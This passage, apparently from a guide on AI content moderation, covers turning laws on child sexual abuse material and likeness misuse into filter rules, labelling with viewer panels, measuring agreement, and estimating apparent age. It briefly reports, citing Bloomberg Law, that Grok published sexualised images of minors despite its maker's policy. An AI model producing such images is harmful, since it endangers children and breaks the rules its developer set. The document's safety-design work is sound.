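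The standard also depends on what the provider can find out. Ofcom expects providers to use relevant information that is "reasonably available". For a social network, that includes captions, comments and age checks, but for a search engine, the list for these offences contains only the content and whatever a complainant supplies. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance and reach different answers about the same picture.

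### Whether splitting the rule helps

Dividing a rule into questions makes it easier for people to audit, but research is mixed on whether doing so also makes a model more accurate.

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided public moderation policies from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 atomic rules, meaning conditions small enough to check one at a time. They also recorded 92 relations between the rules. For example, one rule may apply only if another is met, or an exception for medical content may override a ban. They then collected 2,166 image-text pairs on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. For 1,248 of these, the correct response was that more information about the audience or purpose was needed to decide.

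They tested ten models that handle images and text and compared them with two trained human experts on a subset of the cases. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each possible answer and then averages the results. The maximum is 100.

| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which atomic rules a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out how the rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
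| Recognise whether there is enough evidence to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide the outcome once the missing context is supplied | 67.1 | 91.5 |

Models were less consistent than these scores suggest. When the same picture came with several contexts, the best model got every version right only 35.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the experts. Models were strongest on rules about visible content. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.8 on those but 67.4 on rules about purpose. LLaVAGuard-7B, a small model trained for safety work, had the highest score on visible content, 83.7, but scored only 4.7 on relations between rules.

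Giving models the rule already split into elements did little to help them recognise when they lacked evidence. It changed their scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points, and telling them to reason before answering changed the scores by between −4.4 and +2.2 points. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason not to let a model combine the elements itself. The builder can instead ask it one question at a time and combine the answers in ordinary program code, where "looks under 18 *and* looks like a photograph" always means the same thing. *RuleSafe-VL* didn't test this approach. It also dropped cases that stayed ambiguous after expert review, so all its scores, including the experts', may overstate performance on real traffic.

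Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *VLM as Policy* for KuaiMod, a system they built for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. By analogy with common law, the model learns from decided cases instead of a long written code. For the offline test, they trained it on 24,562 labelled videos. A larger model had written out the reasoning for each video in fixed steps: describe the video, look for violations, check whether the answer is already clear, consult viewers' comments if it isn't, and give a verdict with reasons.

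On a test of 1,000 videos, 422 of which broke the rules, KuaiMod was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 86.6% for a version trained without the fixed steps. The published rates imply that the steps raised the number of violating videos caught from 310 to 357 and cut wrongful flags from 22 to 11. In live trials, user reports fell by 24% on one Kuaishou service and 19% on another.

The test was fairly easy, though. The acceptable videos came from a queue of high-quality material that almost nobody disliked, while the violating ones came from videos with many reports, dislikes or hostile comments. The researchers also kept only videos that annotators agreed on. The steps are stages of an inspection rather than legal elements, so the result supports orderly checking in general more than any particular way of dividing a statute.

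A rule can use both precedents and questions. A list of sexual acts converts well into yes-or-no questions, but for a shifting standard such as "indecent", a set of decided cases that the company updates regularly may work better. KuaiMod's developers could update it daily with only hundreds of new cases. Those cases come from moderators and annoyed users, which is a risk for a legal rule because their views can drift from what a court would decide.

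### Copying the law, or going wider or narrower

A company that has its questions still has to decide how closely their combined answer should match the statute.

Copying the law blocks the smallest amount of lawful material and gives the company a clear reason for each decision. It also takes the most work, because the company needs a version for each country, has to keep up with amendments and rulings, and must have somebody decide whether a picture is, for example, obscene. Even a faithful copy will block some lawful pictures and miss some illegal ones, and for CSAM a miss is usually the more serious mistake.

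A wider rule can remove difficult questions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans sexually explicit content of any kind, so a moderator applying it can decline a request for an explicit picture without deciding whether the person in it looks 17 or 19. A service that allows adult sexual content has to judge age correctly for every such picture. Ofcom says that British law doesn't require a provider to judge whether content is illegal if the provider's own terms cover everything illegal and it applies them properly.

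The harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong, such as artists, sex educators and adults with young faces. Ofcom encourages providers to consider this effect on expression. Exceptions can reduce the harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, puts sexual content involving minors in its strictest category but still lets the models discuss it in non-graphic educational contexts, including people's accounts of abuse they have suffered.

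A wide rule also makes flags less informative. If the brewery banned pictures of anyone who looks under 25, a reviewer who misjudges ages by five years would rarely approve a 17-year-old, but most of the rejected pictures would show adults. This hardly matters for a house rule, but a company that had to report violations to the police would need a second, stricter question before reporting anything.

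The case for a narrow rule is strongest where the consequence is severe. A service might reasonably close an account automatically only when a picture matches known CSAM or reviewers agree that it shows a young child, even though the law covers much more. A narrow rule is much harder to defend as a service's whole policy, because it leaves up material that the company could have recognised as illegal. Under the UK regime, a provider whose terms cover less than the law is not compliant.

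A sensible design can therefore use rules of different widths. The generator declines requests under a wide rule, the reporting team works from questions close to the statute, and automatic penalties apply only in the clearest cases. All three can use the same recorded answers. Width can also differ between elements of one rule. For example, a rule that covers drawings everywhere but protects only real people from sexual deepfakes is wide on realism and narrow on identity.

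### What the developers' rules say

The main developers' published policies are mostly broader than the law on minors. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) is the current policy for Grok, the chatbot that xAI developed.

| Company | Minors | Fictional characters | Real people's likenesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bars sexualising anyone under 18, and CSAM whether or not AI made any of it | Model Spec covers minors "whether fictional or real" | Bars non-consensual intimate content, and use of a likeness without consent that "could confuse authenticity" |
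| Anthropic | Bars sexualising anyone under 18, "regardless of jurisdiction" | Covered, including in roleplay | Bars non-consensual intimate imagery and misleading impersonation; allows clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction |
| SpaceXSI | Bars "sexualizing or exploiting children", with no age stated | Not mentioned | Bars undressing real people or placing them in a sexual context, and deceptive impersonation |

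In all three, the clauses on minors depend on who a person is, and none specifies that a figure counts as a minor if it merely looks under 18. Whoever builds the check must therefore decide the hardest question, which is how to treat an invented adult with a childlike face. The fictional-character clauses help when a story or prompt establishes that someone is a child, but much less when the only evidence is a face. These are rules for users, and the companies' internal instructions may well be more precise.

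The rules on likeness depend more clearly on appearance. OpenAI's clause mentions a "photorealistic image" and the risk of confusion about authenticity, so an obvious caricature would probably pass, as it would under Google's celebrity category. SpaceXSI's clause on undressing has no condition about realism, so a cartoon of a real person could break it. Anthropic relies on disclosure. A convincing imitation may be acceptable if its maker clearly labels it as parody, so a filter for that rule has to check the label as well as the picture.

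Small changes in wording can greatly change what a rule covers. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* did not allow users to "facilitate or depict child abuse of any form". The current clause drops "depict". Read literally, it no longer covers an illustration for a charity leaflet on neglect, as the old wording did, although separate clauses still ban any sexualised depiction. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, the earlier version of SpaceXSI's, barred showing people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". The newer clause also covers any "intimate or sexual context", which could include pictures that aren't pornographic.

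That earlier policy also banned the sexualisation of children, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), Grok published sexualised images of minors on the social network X, in apparent violation of its maker's rule. Someone assessing a product should ask for the questions, defaults and test results behind the published rule.

### Requests for pictures that don't exist yet

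A prompt has no appearance, so a rule for prompts has to rely on what the words state, what they imply and what the model is likely to draw.

Implied ages take more care to identify than stated ones, which are easy to find. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the model refuses to write a sexual story about a high-school freshman, even though the request gives no age in numbers. A school year, a child's job in a play or the name of a known child character can all be evidence of age, and the written rule should list them so that reviewers don't each invent their own criteria.

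A company can measure what a model is likely to draw. The brewery could generate 200 pictures from the prompt "students toasting at a barbecue" and show them to viewers. If viewers say 60 of them include someone who looks under 18, the word "students" is too risky on its own, and the system could change it to "university students in their mid-twenties". The brewery needs to repeat the test for every new model, because the next one may draw students younger. For rules on sexual content, a company can run the same test with ordinary clothed scenes, without generating anything forbidden.

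The right default for an unclear prompt depends on whether the system also has a good check on the output. If it does, it can let a doubtful prompt through and judge the picture. If it doesn't, the prompt check is the only protection and should be stricter. Some products have no picture to check. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* explains that Claude doesn't produce photorealistic images or video, so its rules on fiction and roleplay have to work on text.

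A refused request also has an unclear legal status, since nobody has made an image. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls on US states to "clarify attempt liability" in their laws on CSAM. Until they do, a log should record a refused prompt as a request, separately from flagged images, and include the words that triggered the refusal.

### When the stated age and the picture disagree

If somebody asks the brewery's generator for "a 25-year-old woman with a pint" and the result looks 15, the rule should go by the picture. The number in the prompt is an instruction that the model failed to follow, not evidence of the generated person's age. The rule should also go by the picture when a caption says an invented character is 200 years old, because anyone can write such a caption and it does little to change the impression of a child.

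The reverse case is harder. A generated man looks 30, but his caption says he is 16. Only the depiction matters under the US definition, so he probably doesn't count as a minor. Ofcom accepts captions as evidence of age, so a British moderator might reach a different answer. Captions also count under England's 2026 offence on pretending to be under 16, unless the pretence is fanciful. A company that wants one rule for every country will usually count a person as under 18 if they look it *or* if the text says so. That rule is broader than some of the statutes, and it will also catch captions that are mistakes or jokes.

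Real photographs need an exception where the law depends on true age, because a verified age check can then settle the matter.

Reviewers who read the caption "aged 25" before they look at a face may well think the person looks older than they otherwise would. In disputed cases, they can answer the age question twice, first from the picture alone and then with the caption. The log will then have an answer for statutes that allow context and for those that don't.

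## Collecting viewers' judgments and handling disagreement

A single reviewer who decides whether most adults would think the person in a picture is under 18 is guessing what other people would say. A company can instead show the picture to a group of adults and count their answers. Those answers become the labels that train and test the filter, so it matters a lot who the adults are, how many take part and what they see.

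### Whom to ask, and what

In most of the statutes that name a viewer, that viewer is an ordinary member of the public, so the natural panel is a sample of adults from the country whose law applies, with a mix of ages, sexes, ethnic groups and levels of education. Staff are a poor substitute because they may be too alike and too familiar with the images. The brewery's marketing team might all be about 28, and after looking at hundreds of generated barbecues they no longer see one as a stranger would. Paid volunteers from a survey website are better, though the company should compare their make-up with census figures and give extra weight to the judgments of underrepresented groups.

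Suspected CSAM should not be shown to a public panel, because showing it to volunteers could itself be a crime and would be a terrible thing to do to them. Instead, the panel can judge age and realism on lawful pictures of clothed people from the same generator, while specialists with legal authority to view illegal material judge the sexual content. However, clothing and setting affect how old someone looks, so the panel's answers about a portrait at a barbecue, for example, may not carry over exactly to other pictures.

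Panel members should see the picture at the size a user would receive it, without the prompt, the filter's score or anybody else's answer. They should be asked for their own impression, as in "Does anyone in this picture look under 18 to you?" The company counts the answers, so panel members don't have to predict what most people would say.

It's best to keep the word "reasonable" out of the question put to viewers. In 2018 the legal scholar Kevin Tobia surveyed more than two hundred people about thirteen legally relevant quantities, such as how many weeks late a building project may run. According to Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco's summary in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, the amount people called reasonable fell between what they thought average and what they thought ideal. Jaeger (2021) ran four experiments on how lay people judge behaviour and found that their answers depended on what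 others do, not on whether a precaution was worth its cost. In *How to make a reasonable person*, participants imagined the reasonable person as a version of the defendant who kept the defendant's normal attributes.

These experiments were about conduct rather than pictures, but they suggest that the word "reasonable" makes people think about what others normally do and what they ought to do. Someone asked whether a reasonable person would think a man is under 18 may start wondering how careful a viewer should be, instead of simply reporting how old he looks, which is what an appearance-based test needs.

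### Agreement beyond chance

Before using the answers, the company should check how often people agree about the same picture. Suppose two reviewers each label 100 pictures by whether the person shown looks under 18.

| | Reviewer B: yes | Reviewer B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewer A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pictures, which sounds good. But each says "yes" 30% of the time, so even if they answered at random at those rates, they would both say "yes" on 9% of the pictures (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "no" on 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Chance alone would give 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually filled:

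kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. *Privacy in consumer wearable technologies*, a study in which two raters scored company policies, uses a typical scale in which above 0.80 is excellent, 0.60 to 0.80 is substantial, 0.40 to 0.60 is moderate, and anything lower is a sign of serious ambiguity. These bands are only conventions. With 100 pictures, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.52 runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71, so the brewery couldn't be sure which band its reviewers belong in.

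Raw agreement is most misleading when "yes" is rare. If the two reviewers had agreed on 5 "yes" and 85 "no" pictures and split on 10, five each way, their raw agreement would rise to 90% while kappa fell to 0.44. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2019) reports a similar gap. Five people working with a UK police force sorted images from a completed case into indecent images of children and everything else. The ten pairs agreed on 87% to 95% of images, but their kappas ran from 0.39 to 0.73, and only four pairs reached the study's cutoff of 0.61. The two coders with the lowest kappa agreed on only 31% of the images that either had called indecent.

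Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, which is easy to confuse with accuracy. If two reviewers both assume that anyone with freckles is a teenager, their kappa will be high even when their age judgments are wrong.

### What police specialists agree on

Four of the five coders in the 2019 study didn't classify such images in their current jobs. A follow-up, *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material* (Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis, 2021), used five analysts from a UK police force who did so daily. Working alone, each analyst assigned 99 images from closed cases to one of the three severity categories that English courts use and estimated the child's age.

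The analysts agreed almost perfectly on severity, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.91. They agreed much less on age. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, which suits numbers better than yes-or-no labels and also has a maximum of 1. It was 0.63 when analysts had to give the same age, and 0.73 when one analyst could guess consistently higher than another. The highest and lowest estimates for a typical image were four or five years apart.

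The analysts only have to decide whether someone is under 18, and they don't normally estimate exact ages. But that decision was fairly easy for these images, which came from cases that had ended in conviction. No analyst put any child above 16. The 0.91 is therefore weak evidence of how well analysts would agree about someone who could be 17 or 20, which is where a filter most needs good labels.

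In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) worked with Dutch police reviewers on 2,031 images and videos. Two reviewers classified about half of the items without seeing earlier votes, and the rest with those votes visible.

| | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Kappa, all items | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
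| Kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Almost all the improvement was on still images, which offer fewer clues than videos. This is consistent with people relying on a colleague's answer when they are unsure, as one reviewer admitted doing. The two phases used different items, which may also explain some of the improvement. Companies should still hide earlier votes when they collect labels, because a kappa of 0.893 between people who can see each other's answers partly reflects copying.

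Even with votes visible, at least one of three reviewers dissented on 8.4% of the records. Rottier and colleagues at one point discuss this figure as if it were a false positive rate, which goes too far because a split vote doesn't show who was wrong.

Specialists differ from the public more in the threshold they apply than in what they see. The UK analysts said they tried to imagine whether a jury would be sure, and if they were second-guessing themselves, they chose the less serious category or left the image out. A Dutch reviewer said that a mere suspicion that someone was underage wasn't enough to classify a file as CSAM. This caution makes sense for people who may have to defend a decision in court, but a filter trained on their labels will be as cautious as a criminal court and will miss pictures that meet only Ofcom's lower standard of reasonable grounds to infer.

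There is little sign that specialists' judgments differ much from lay people's. Kloess and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which doctors judged the age of sexually mature young women no better than lay people did. In a New Zealand survey, *Assessing the internal structure of the COPINE scale*, prison-service psychologists and students agreed closely when ranking offences by seriousness, though they read descriptions and saw no images.

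### How many viewers a picture needs

Six out of ten panel members might think a man in a generated barbecue picture looks under 18. That doesn't establish that most people would think so, because ten is a small sample of the adult public and another ten might have split four to six.

A 95% interval gives the range of public opinion that is compatible with the sample. The Wilson formula works well for small panels, where *p* is the share who said yes, *n* is the number of viewers and *z* is 1.96:

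(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Viewers who say "under 18" | 95% interval for the public |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 220 of 400 | 50% to 60% |

If six of ten viewers agree, that reveals almost nothing about what most viewers would say. Even eight of ten doesn't quite rule out an even split among viewers in general, but nine of ten does. This suggests working in two stages: ask ten people about every picture, accept the answer if at least nine agree, and ask 90 more about the rest. The company should fix those numbers in advance, because someone who recalculates after every answer and stops as soon as the confidence interval excludes 50% will too often stop after a chance run of similar answers.

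By the same arithmetic, the common practice of using three reviewers is reliable when most people would agree about a picture, but much less so when opinion is divided. If 95% of people would say yes, three randomly chosen viewers will produce a majority for "no" less than 1% of the time, but if only 60% would say yes, that rises to 35%. One organisation that Rottier and colleagues interviewed had dropped from three reviewers to two after finding that the third added little, while another requires several assessments whenever the subject looks 14 or older. For ordinary moderation, the researchers recommend two independent reviews and a third only when a reviewer flags doubt. Fewer reviews also expose fewer people to traumatic material, a burden that everyone they interviewed mentioned.

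Training and test sets call for different ways of dividing the same number of answers. If the brewery can collect 50,000 answers, it could show 10,000 training pictures to five people each, since a model can average out the noise over many similar pictures. For a test set, it would do better to show 500 pictures to 100 people each, because each label has to be reliable on its own.

None of these intervals covers a badly chosen panel. Four hundred answers from retired headteachers give a precise estimate of what retired headteachers think.

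### Why viewers disagree

Viewers sometimes disagree because the picture is unclear. In the 2021 study, the analysts' age estimates for one image were 14 years apart, and when the lead researcher looked at it again, the camera angle made it very ambiguous. The panel should see the version users would receive, even if a sharper one exists. If that version is blurred, letting viewers answer "can't tell" is better than sharpening it, which would test a different picture. The written rule can then set a default for that answer.

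Other disagreements come from an unclear rule, and adding viewers only measures them more precisely. The Dutch reviewers most often explained their disagreements by saying that one of them had recognised a picture as part of a known illegal series. Under Dutch case law, a picture that looks neutral by itself can count as CSAM because of the series it belongs to. The UK analysts said they judge each image by itself even when they recognise the set. Reviewers from the two countries could therefore disagree about a file even though each followed the local rule correctly. The Dutch reviewers were also unsure whether text embedded in a picture could make it illegal. The remedy is to settle the point in writing, relabel the affected pictures and check whether kappa rises on a fresh set.

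Practice rounds help with this too. The raters in the wearables study discussed sample policies before they began. With a public panel, though, practice should cover only what the question means, because a coordinator who corrects people's impressions of age teaches them to stop judging as ordinary viewers.

The remaining disagreement reflects real differences between viewers. A parent of teenagers and a student may judge the same clear portrait differently even when they understand the question in the same way. Reviewers in both police studies also found age harder to judge in some ethnic groups than in others, so a panel's make-up can change the result. When viewers disagree for reasons like these, the company should recruit more widely and record the split. Making them talk until they agree would produce a consensus that doesn't exist among the public.

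Showing some of the pictures to the same people again two weeks later is a simple way to tell these causes apart. If people change their answers, the picture is probably unclear, or they are bored. If they give the same answers, asking for their reasons usually shows whether they understood the instructions differently or judged the age differently.

### Turning answers into a label

Majority vote is the simplest way to combine viewers' judgments, but it discards how strongly they agreed. The label is "yes" whether 51 or 98 of 100 viewers say a woman looks under 18, so the filter learns to treat a near-even split and near-unanimity alike. Majority vote also sets the legal standard at 50% before anyone has considered whether "would conclude" means a bare majority of viewers or something stronger.

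Keeping the whole distribution avoids both problems. The label becomes 0.51 or 0.98, and the model learns to predict that share. The usual penalty, for a true share *q* and a prediction *p*, is −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)], which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If training succeeds, a score of 0.7 means that about 70% of viewers would say yes, and the company can move its threshold later without collecting new labels. It should store each viewer's answers as well as the totals, because the US test needs the share of viewers who thought the person shown looked *both* under 18 and real. A share of 0.5 could mean that half the public firmly disagrees with the other half or that everyone was guessing. Asking viewers how confident they are distinguishes these cases.

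An older method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, gives unreliable raters less weight. It starts from the majority answers, estimates how often each rater departs from them, adjusts the weights, recalculates the answers and repeats until nothing changes. It was designed for questions with a hidden true answer, such as a diagnosis. It can do harm in an appearance-based test, because a person who sees most 20-year-olds as teenagers is part of the public whose impression counts, not someone making an error. Removing people who click at random is fine, and including a few pictures of obvious pensioners will identify them.

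A company can also choose the panel's make-up. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced *jury learning* in 2022 to classify toxic online comments. Their model learned to predict how each annotator would label a comment. A developer could then specify a jury, say six men and six women with half of them over 50. The system would pick matching annotators, predict each one's answer and combine the answers into a verdict. When practitioners specified their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

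Later work has mostly supplied better data for this approach. For the DICES dataset (2023), dozens of people from different backgrounds rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. DIVE (2025) collected similar ratings of generated images across 1,000 prompts and found that demographic groups differed in the harm they perceived.

For a rule about harassment, there's a good argument for giving extra jury seats to the people it targets. A legal test leaves the developer less freedom. If the statute names an ordinary person, the jury should resemble the adult public, and a developer who fills it with anxious parents has replaced the viewer the law specifies. Jury learning is still useful for checking how sensitive a label is to who is judging. If a picture's label changes whenever the jurors are ten years older, the picture belongs with the disputed cases.

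### Language models as stand-in viewers

Human panels cost money, so it would help if a language model could replace them. Arbel (2025) tested this in *The Generative Reasonable Person* by repeating three studies of lay judgment with models from several developers. Each answer came from a session with no memory of the others, and Arbel often told the model to answer as a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education. Arbel assigned sessions to different versions of a scenario, as an experimenter would assign people.

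The models' judgments usually shifted in the same direction as people's, but by different amounts. In the study of carelessness, participants rated someone who skipped a precaution 4.98 points more negligent on a 21-point scale when 90% of people took that precaution than when 10% did. The models' ratings differed by 9.71 points. Whether the precaution was cheap changed people's ratings by only 1.11 points, which could be chance, but changed the models' ratings by 4.41 points.

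A study of deception and consent gave a similar result. People saw more consent when the lie was about reward points than when it was about what the product was, and the ratings from seven of eight models followed the same pattern. But the models' ratings were lower. On a seven-point scale, people averaged 4.72 for the lie about points and 3.68 for the lie about the product, while the models averaged 2.42 and 2.08. In the last study, on hidden fees, five of eight models gave judgments closer to those of lay people than to those of legally trained people, a split that could easily occur by chance.

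Arbel regards direction as the main test and warns about the amounts, but a filter depends on the amounts. Knowing that the public finds one face younger than another doesn't help if the model estimates that 85% would take the younger-looking one for under 18 and the true figure is 60%.

Models' answers can also vary less than people's. Patel and colleagues put 25 questions about reasonable quantities to 26 models and compared the answers with those of 500 people, about half of whom had answered the same questions. The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models were more uniform. For example, most models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering. The researchers describe the overall match as good, but the median answer for how long a government may reasonably detain an immigrant before removal was 10 days for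 people and 90 for models. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

A thousand runs of a model therefore can't replace a thousand viewers. They give a very narrow interval around the model's typical answer, but models flatten the distribution of human answers, which the company may want to measure. Arbel argues that models' tendency towards majority views suits a standard built on ordinary people, and *Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) proposes that courts use such patterns as evidence when applying open-ended standards. That may be reasonable for text, but both experiments used only written questions, so neither shows that a model's judgments of faces match the public's.

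Newer models may do better, and a company can test one by having it label several hundred pictures that a human panel has already judged. Until a model passes that test, it is most useful for trying out draft questions and finding confusing ones before the company pays people to answer them.

### What courts expect of a survey

Courts have counted viewers' impressions for decades, mainly in trademark cases, where the issue is often whether shoppers would confuse one brand with another. An early objection was that survey answers are hearsay, since the respondents don't testify. In *Zippo v. Rogers Imports* (1963), a federal court in New York admitted a survey anyway, partly because the answers were evidence of what respondents believed at the time. In *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976), interviewers showed people the defendant's product and asked who they thought made it, and why. The Seventh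 Circuit found the results persuasive, and the format is still used because the question doesn't suggest an answer.

In *USPTO v. Booking.com* (2020), the Supreme Court held that whether a name is generic depends on what consumers take it to mean. The evidence included a survey in which about 75% of respondents identified "Booking.com" as a brand. Justice Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that 33% had said the same of "Washingmachine.com", which wasn't a company. Control questions like this one help reveal unreliable answers. If 10% of the brewery's panel say that an obvious 50-year-old looks under 18, some of the "yes" answers to every other picture are probably noise too.

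Lawyers attack surveys for asking the wrong people, using leading questions, leaving out a control or letting interviewers know which side is paying. A company that expects to defend its labels should keep records of how it handled each of these, but it shouldn't adopt the percentages that courts accept in trademark cases. US courts have often treated net confusion of about 15% as support for a trademark claim, because the claim requires only that an appreciable number of shoppers be confused. A statute about what an ordinary person "would conclude" surely requires a higher percentage.

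Judges differ on how much they want survey evidence. During argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a case about a statute's wording, Chief Justice Roberts suggested that the most useful approach might be to "take a poll of 100 ordinary speakers of English" (quoted by Arbel). English courts are less receptive. In *Interflora v. Marks & Spencer* (2012), the Court of Appeal said judges should admit a survey only if it is likely to be of real value and worth its cost, since a judge can usually assess an ordinary consumer's reaction without one. Criminal jurors are in much the same position because they can look at the picture themselves.

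## Measuring apparent age

A jury or a company's panel of a hundred adults can judge how old someone in a picture looks, but neither can keep up with a generator that makes thousands of pictures an hour. A filter needs software that estimates how old viewers would think the person is. Developers have trained most age-estimation software to estimate people's actual age instead.

### True, stated and apparent age

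The brewery's actor, Sam, has a true age of 24 and an apparent age of 16. If the advert's caption reads "Sam, 21", Sam's stated age is 21. Apparent age is a property of the picture more than of the person, since Sam might pass for 22 in a suit under harsh lighting.

A perfect estimator of true age would return 24 for Sam and approve an advert that breaks the house rule. Real software can't estimate true age perfectly, because it has only the picture to work from. If a developer trains it on photographs with known birth dates and penalises squared errors, it learns to predict the average true age of people who look like Sam. If the developer trains it on viewers' guesses instead, it learns to predict the average guess. The two predictions match only if viewers are right, on average, about people who look like Sam.

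### Datasets built from guesses

ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs machine learning competitions, organised the best-known early contest on apparent age in 2015. Escalera and colleagues describe it in *ChaLearn Looking at People 2015*. The organisers collected about 4,700 pictures and had at least ten people guess the age of the person in each. The label for a picture was the mean of the guesses, *μ*, together with their standard deviation, *σ*, which measures how widely they were spread. For an estimate *x*, the error was:

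error = 1 − exp(−(*x* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

The error is 0 when the estimate equals the mean guess and approaches 1 as the estimate moves away, rising more slowly when the guesses are more spread out. Suppose viewers' guesses for two of the brewery's portraits both average 20, and the software estimates 24 for each. The error is 0.86 for a portrait whose guesses have a standard deviation of 2 years, but 0.27 if the standard deviation is 5 years, because many viewers' guesses were also several years from the mean.

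The winning system, DEX, had an average error of 0.265, compared with the organisers' human reference score of 0.34. A good model can therefore predict a crowd's average guess better than one person can. Its developers, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, first trained it on about half a million photographs of celebrities, whose true ages they calculated from birth dates, and then adjusted it using the contest's guesses, which is a sensible method when guesses are scarce. A follow-up dataset from 2017, APPA-REAL, has both true and apparent ages for 7,591 pictures, with roughly 38 guesses for each, so a developer can measure the difference between true and apparent age.

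To apply an appearance-based test, the filter needs the share of viewers who would say "under 18", which depends on the spread of their guesses as well as the mean. If the guesses follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the share is Φ((18 − *μ*)/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Mean guess | Standard deviation | Viewers who guess under 18 |
|---|---|---|
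| 20 | 2 years | 16% |
| 20 | 5 years | 34% |
| 17 | 2 years | 69% |
| 17 | 5 years | 58% |

Guesses don't always follow a bell curve. If half the panel guesses that a woman is 15 and the other half guesses 25, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 5, so the formula puts 34% of guesses under 18 when the real share is 50%. The whole distribution is the safer label here too. Unlike answers to a yes-or-no question about 18, guesses in years can also be used for other age limits, such as the limit of 16 in England's 2026 offence on pretending to be a child.

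### How well people judge age near 18

In *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* (2018), Clifford, Watson and White found that people shown passport-style photographs overestimated the ages of young faces and underestimated those of old ones. Each guess was also biased towards the age of the previous face. A 19-year-old may therefore look older after pictures of pensioners than after pictures of schoolchildren, so a company should show each panel member the pictures in a different random order.

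Facial expressions also affect how old people look, though studies disagree about the direction. In *Let me guess how old you are* (2012), Voelkle and colleagues had 154 adults judge 2,052 photographs of 171 people and found that viewers were most likely to underestimate the ages of happy faces. In *Biases in human perception of facial age* (2022), Ganel, Sofer and Goodale found that smiling made people look older. Voelkle and colleagues also found that young and old viewers were each more accurate about their own age group, which is another reason to recruit a panel of mixed ages.

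These biases are errors when the law depends on a real person's true age, as UK law does for photographs. An appearance-based test depends instead on the ordinary person's impression, biases included. If the public overestimates the age of a certain kind of teenage face, the higher age is the correct apparent age for an invented face of that kind.

Using specialists doesn't solve this problem, as the spread of the UK police analysts' age estimates showed. Doctors have used the Tanner scale, which divides physical development during puberty into five stages. Prosecutors in the United States have called expert witnesses who used the scale to testify that someone in a picture was a minor.

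Tanner himself objected to this use of his scale in *Misuse of Tanner puberty stages to estimate chronologic age*, a 1998 letter with the paediatrician Arlan Rosenbloom. The scale measures how far someone has developed, and its designers never meant it to establish a person's age in years. People pass through the stages at very different ages, and some adults never reach the last one. Rosenbloom and colleagues tested this in *Tanner Stage 4 Breast Development in Adults* (2012) by having physicians assess published pictures of adult women. The physicians placed a substantial minority of the women in the fourth stage, which some expert witnesses had treated as proof that a woman was under 18.

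Staging can still help with young children, who are clearly minors. Near 18, it is a poor guide to true age and also to apparent age, since ordinary viewers don't examine pictures that way. A developer who buys expert labels should ask whether the experts used staging.

### What the NIST tests measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent tests of software that estimates true age from faces. In its 2014 test, which used a database of 6 million images, the best algorithm was off by an average of 4.3 years in either direction (its mean absolute error), and 67% of its estimates were within five years of the true age. In 2024, NIST tested six newer algorithms, and the lowest mean absolute error on visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a figure of 3.08 years, which may well be the same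 result.

An error of three years is large for a filter with a limit at 18. If a tool's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a mean absolute error of 3 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.8 years, which would give the following results.

| True age | Chance that the tool estimates under 18 |
|---|---|
| 14 | 86% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 17 | 61% |
| 19 | 39% |
| 20 | 30% |
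| 22 | 14% |
| 25 | 3% |

Actual tools may do worse than this simple model predicts. For the 2014 result, the model implies that a 17-year-old had a 23% chance of passing for 21 or older, but NIST measured 29% for the most accurate algorithm. An algorithm that overestimates age on average would produce that kind of gap.

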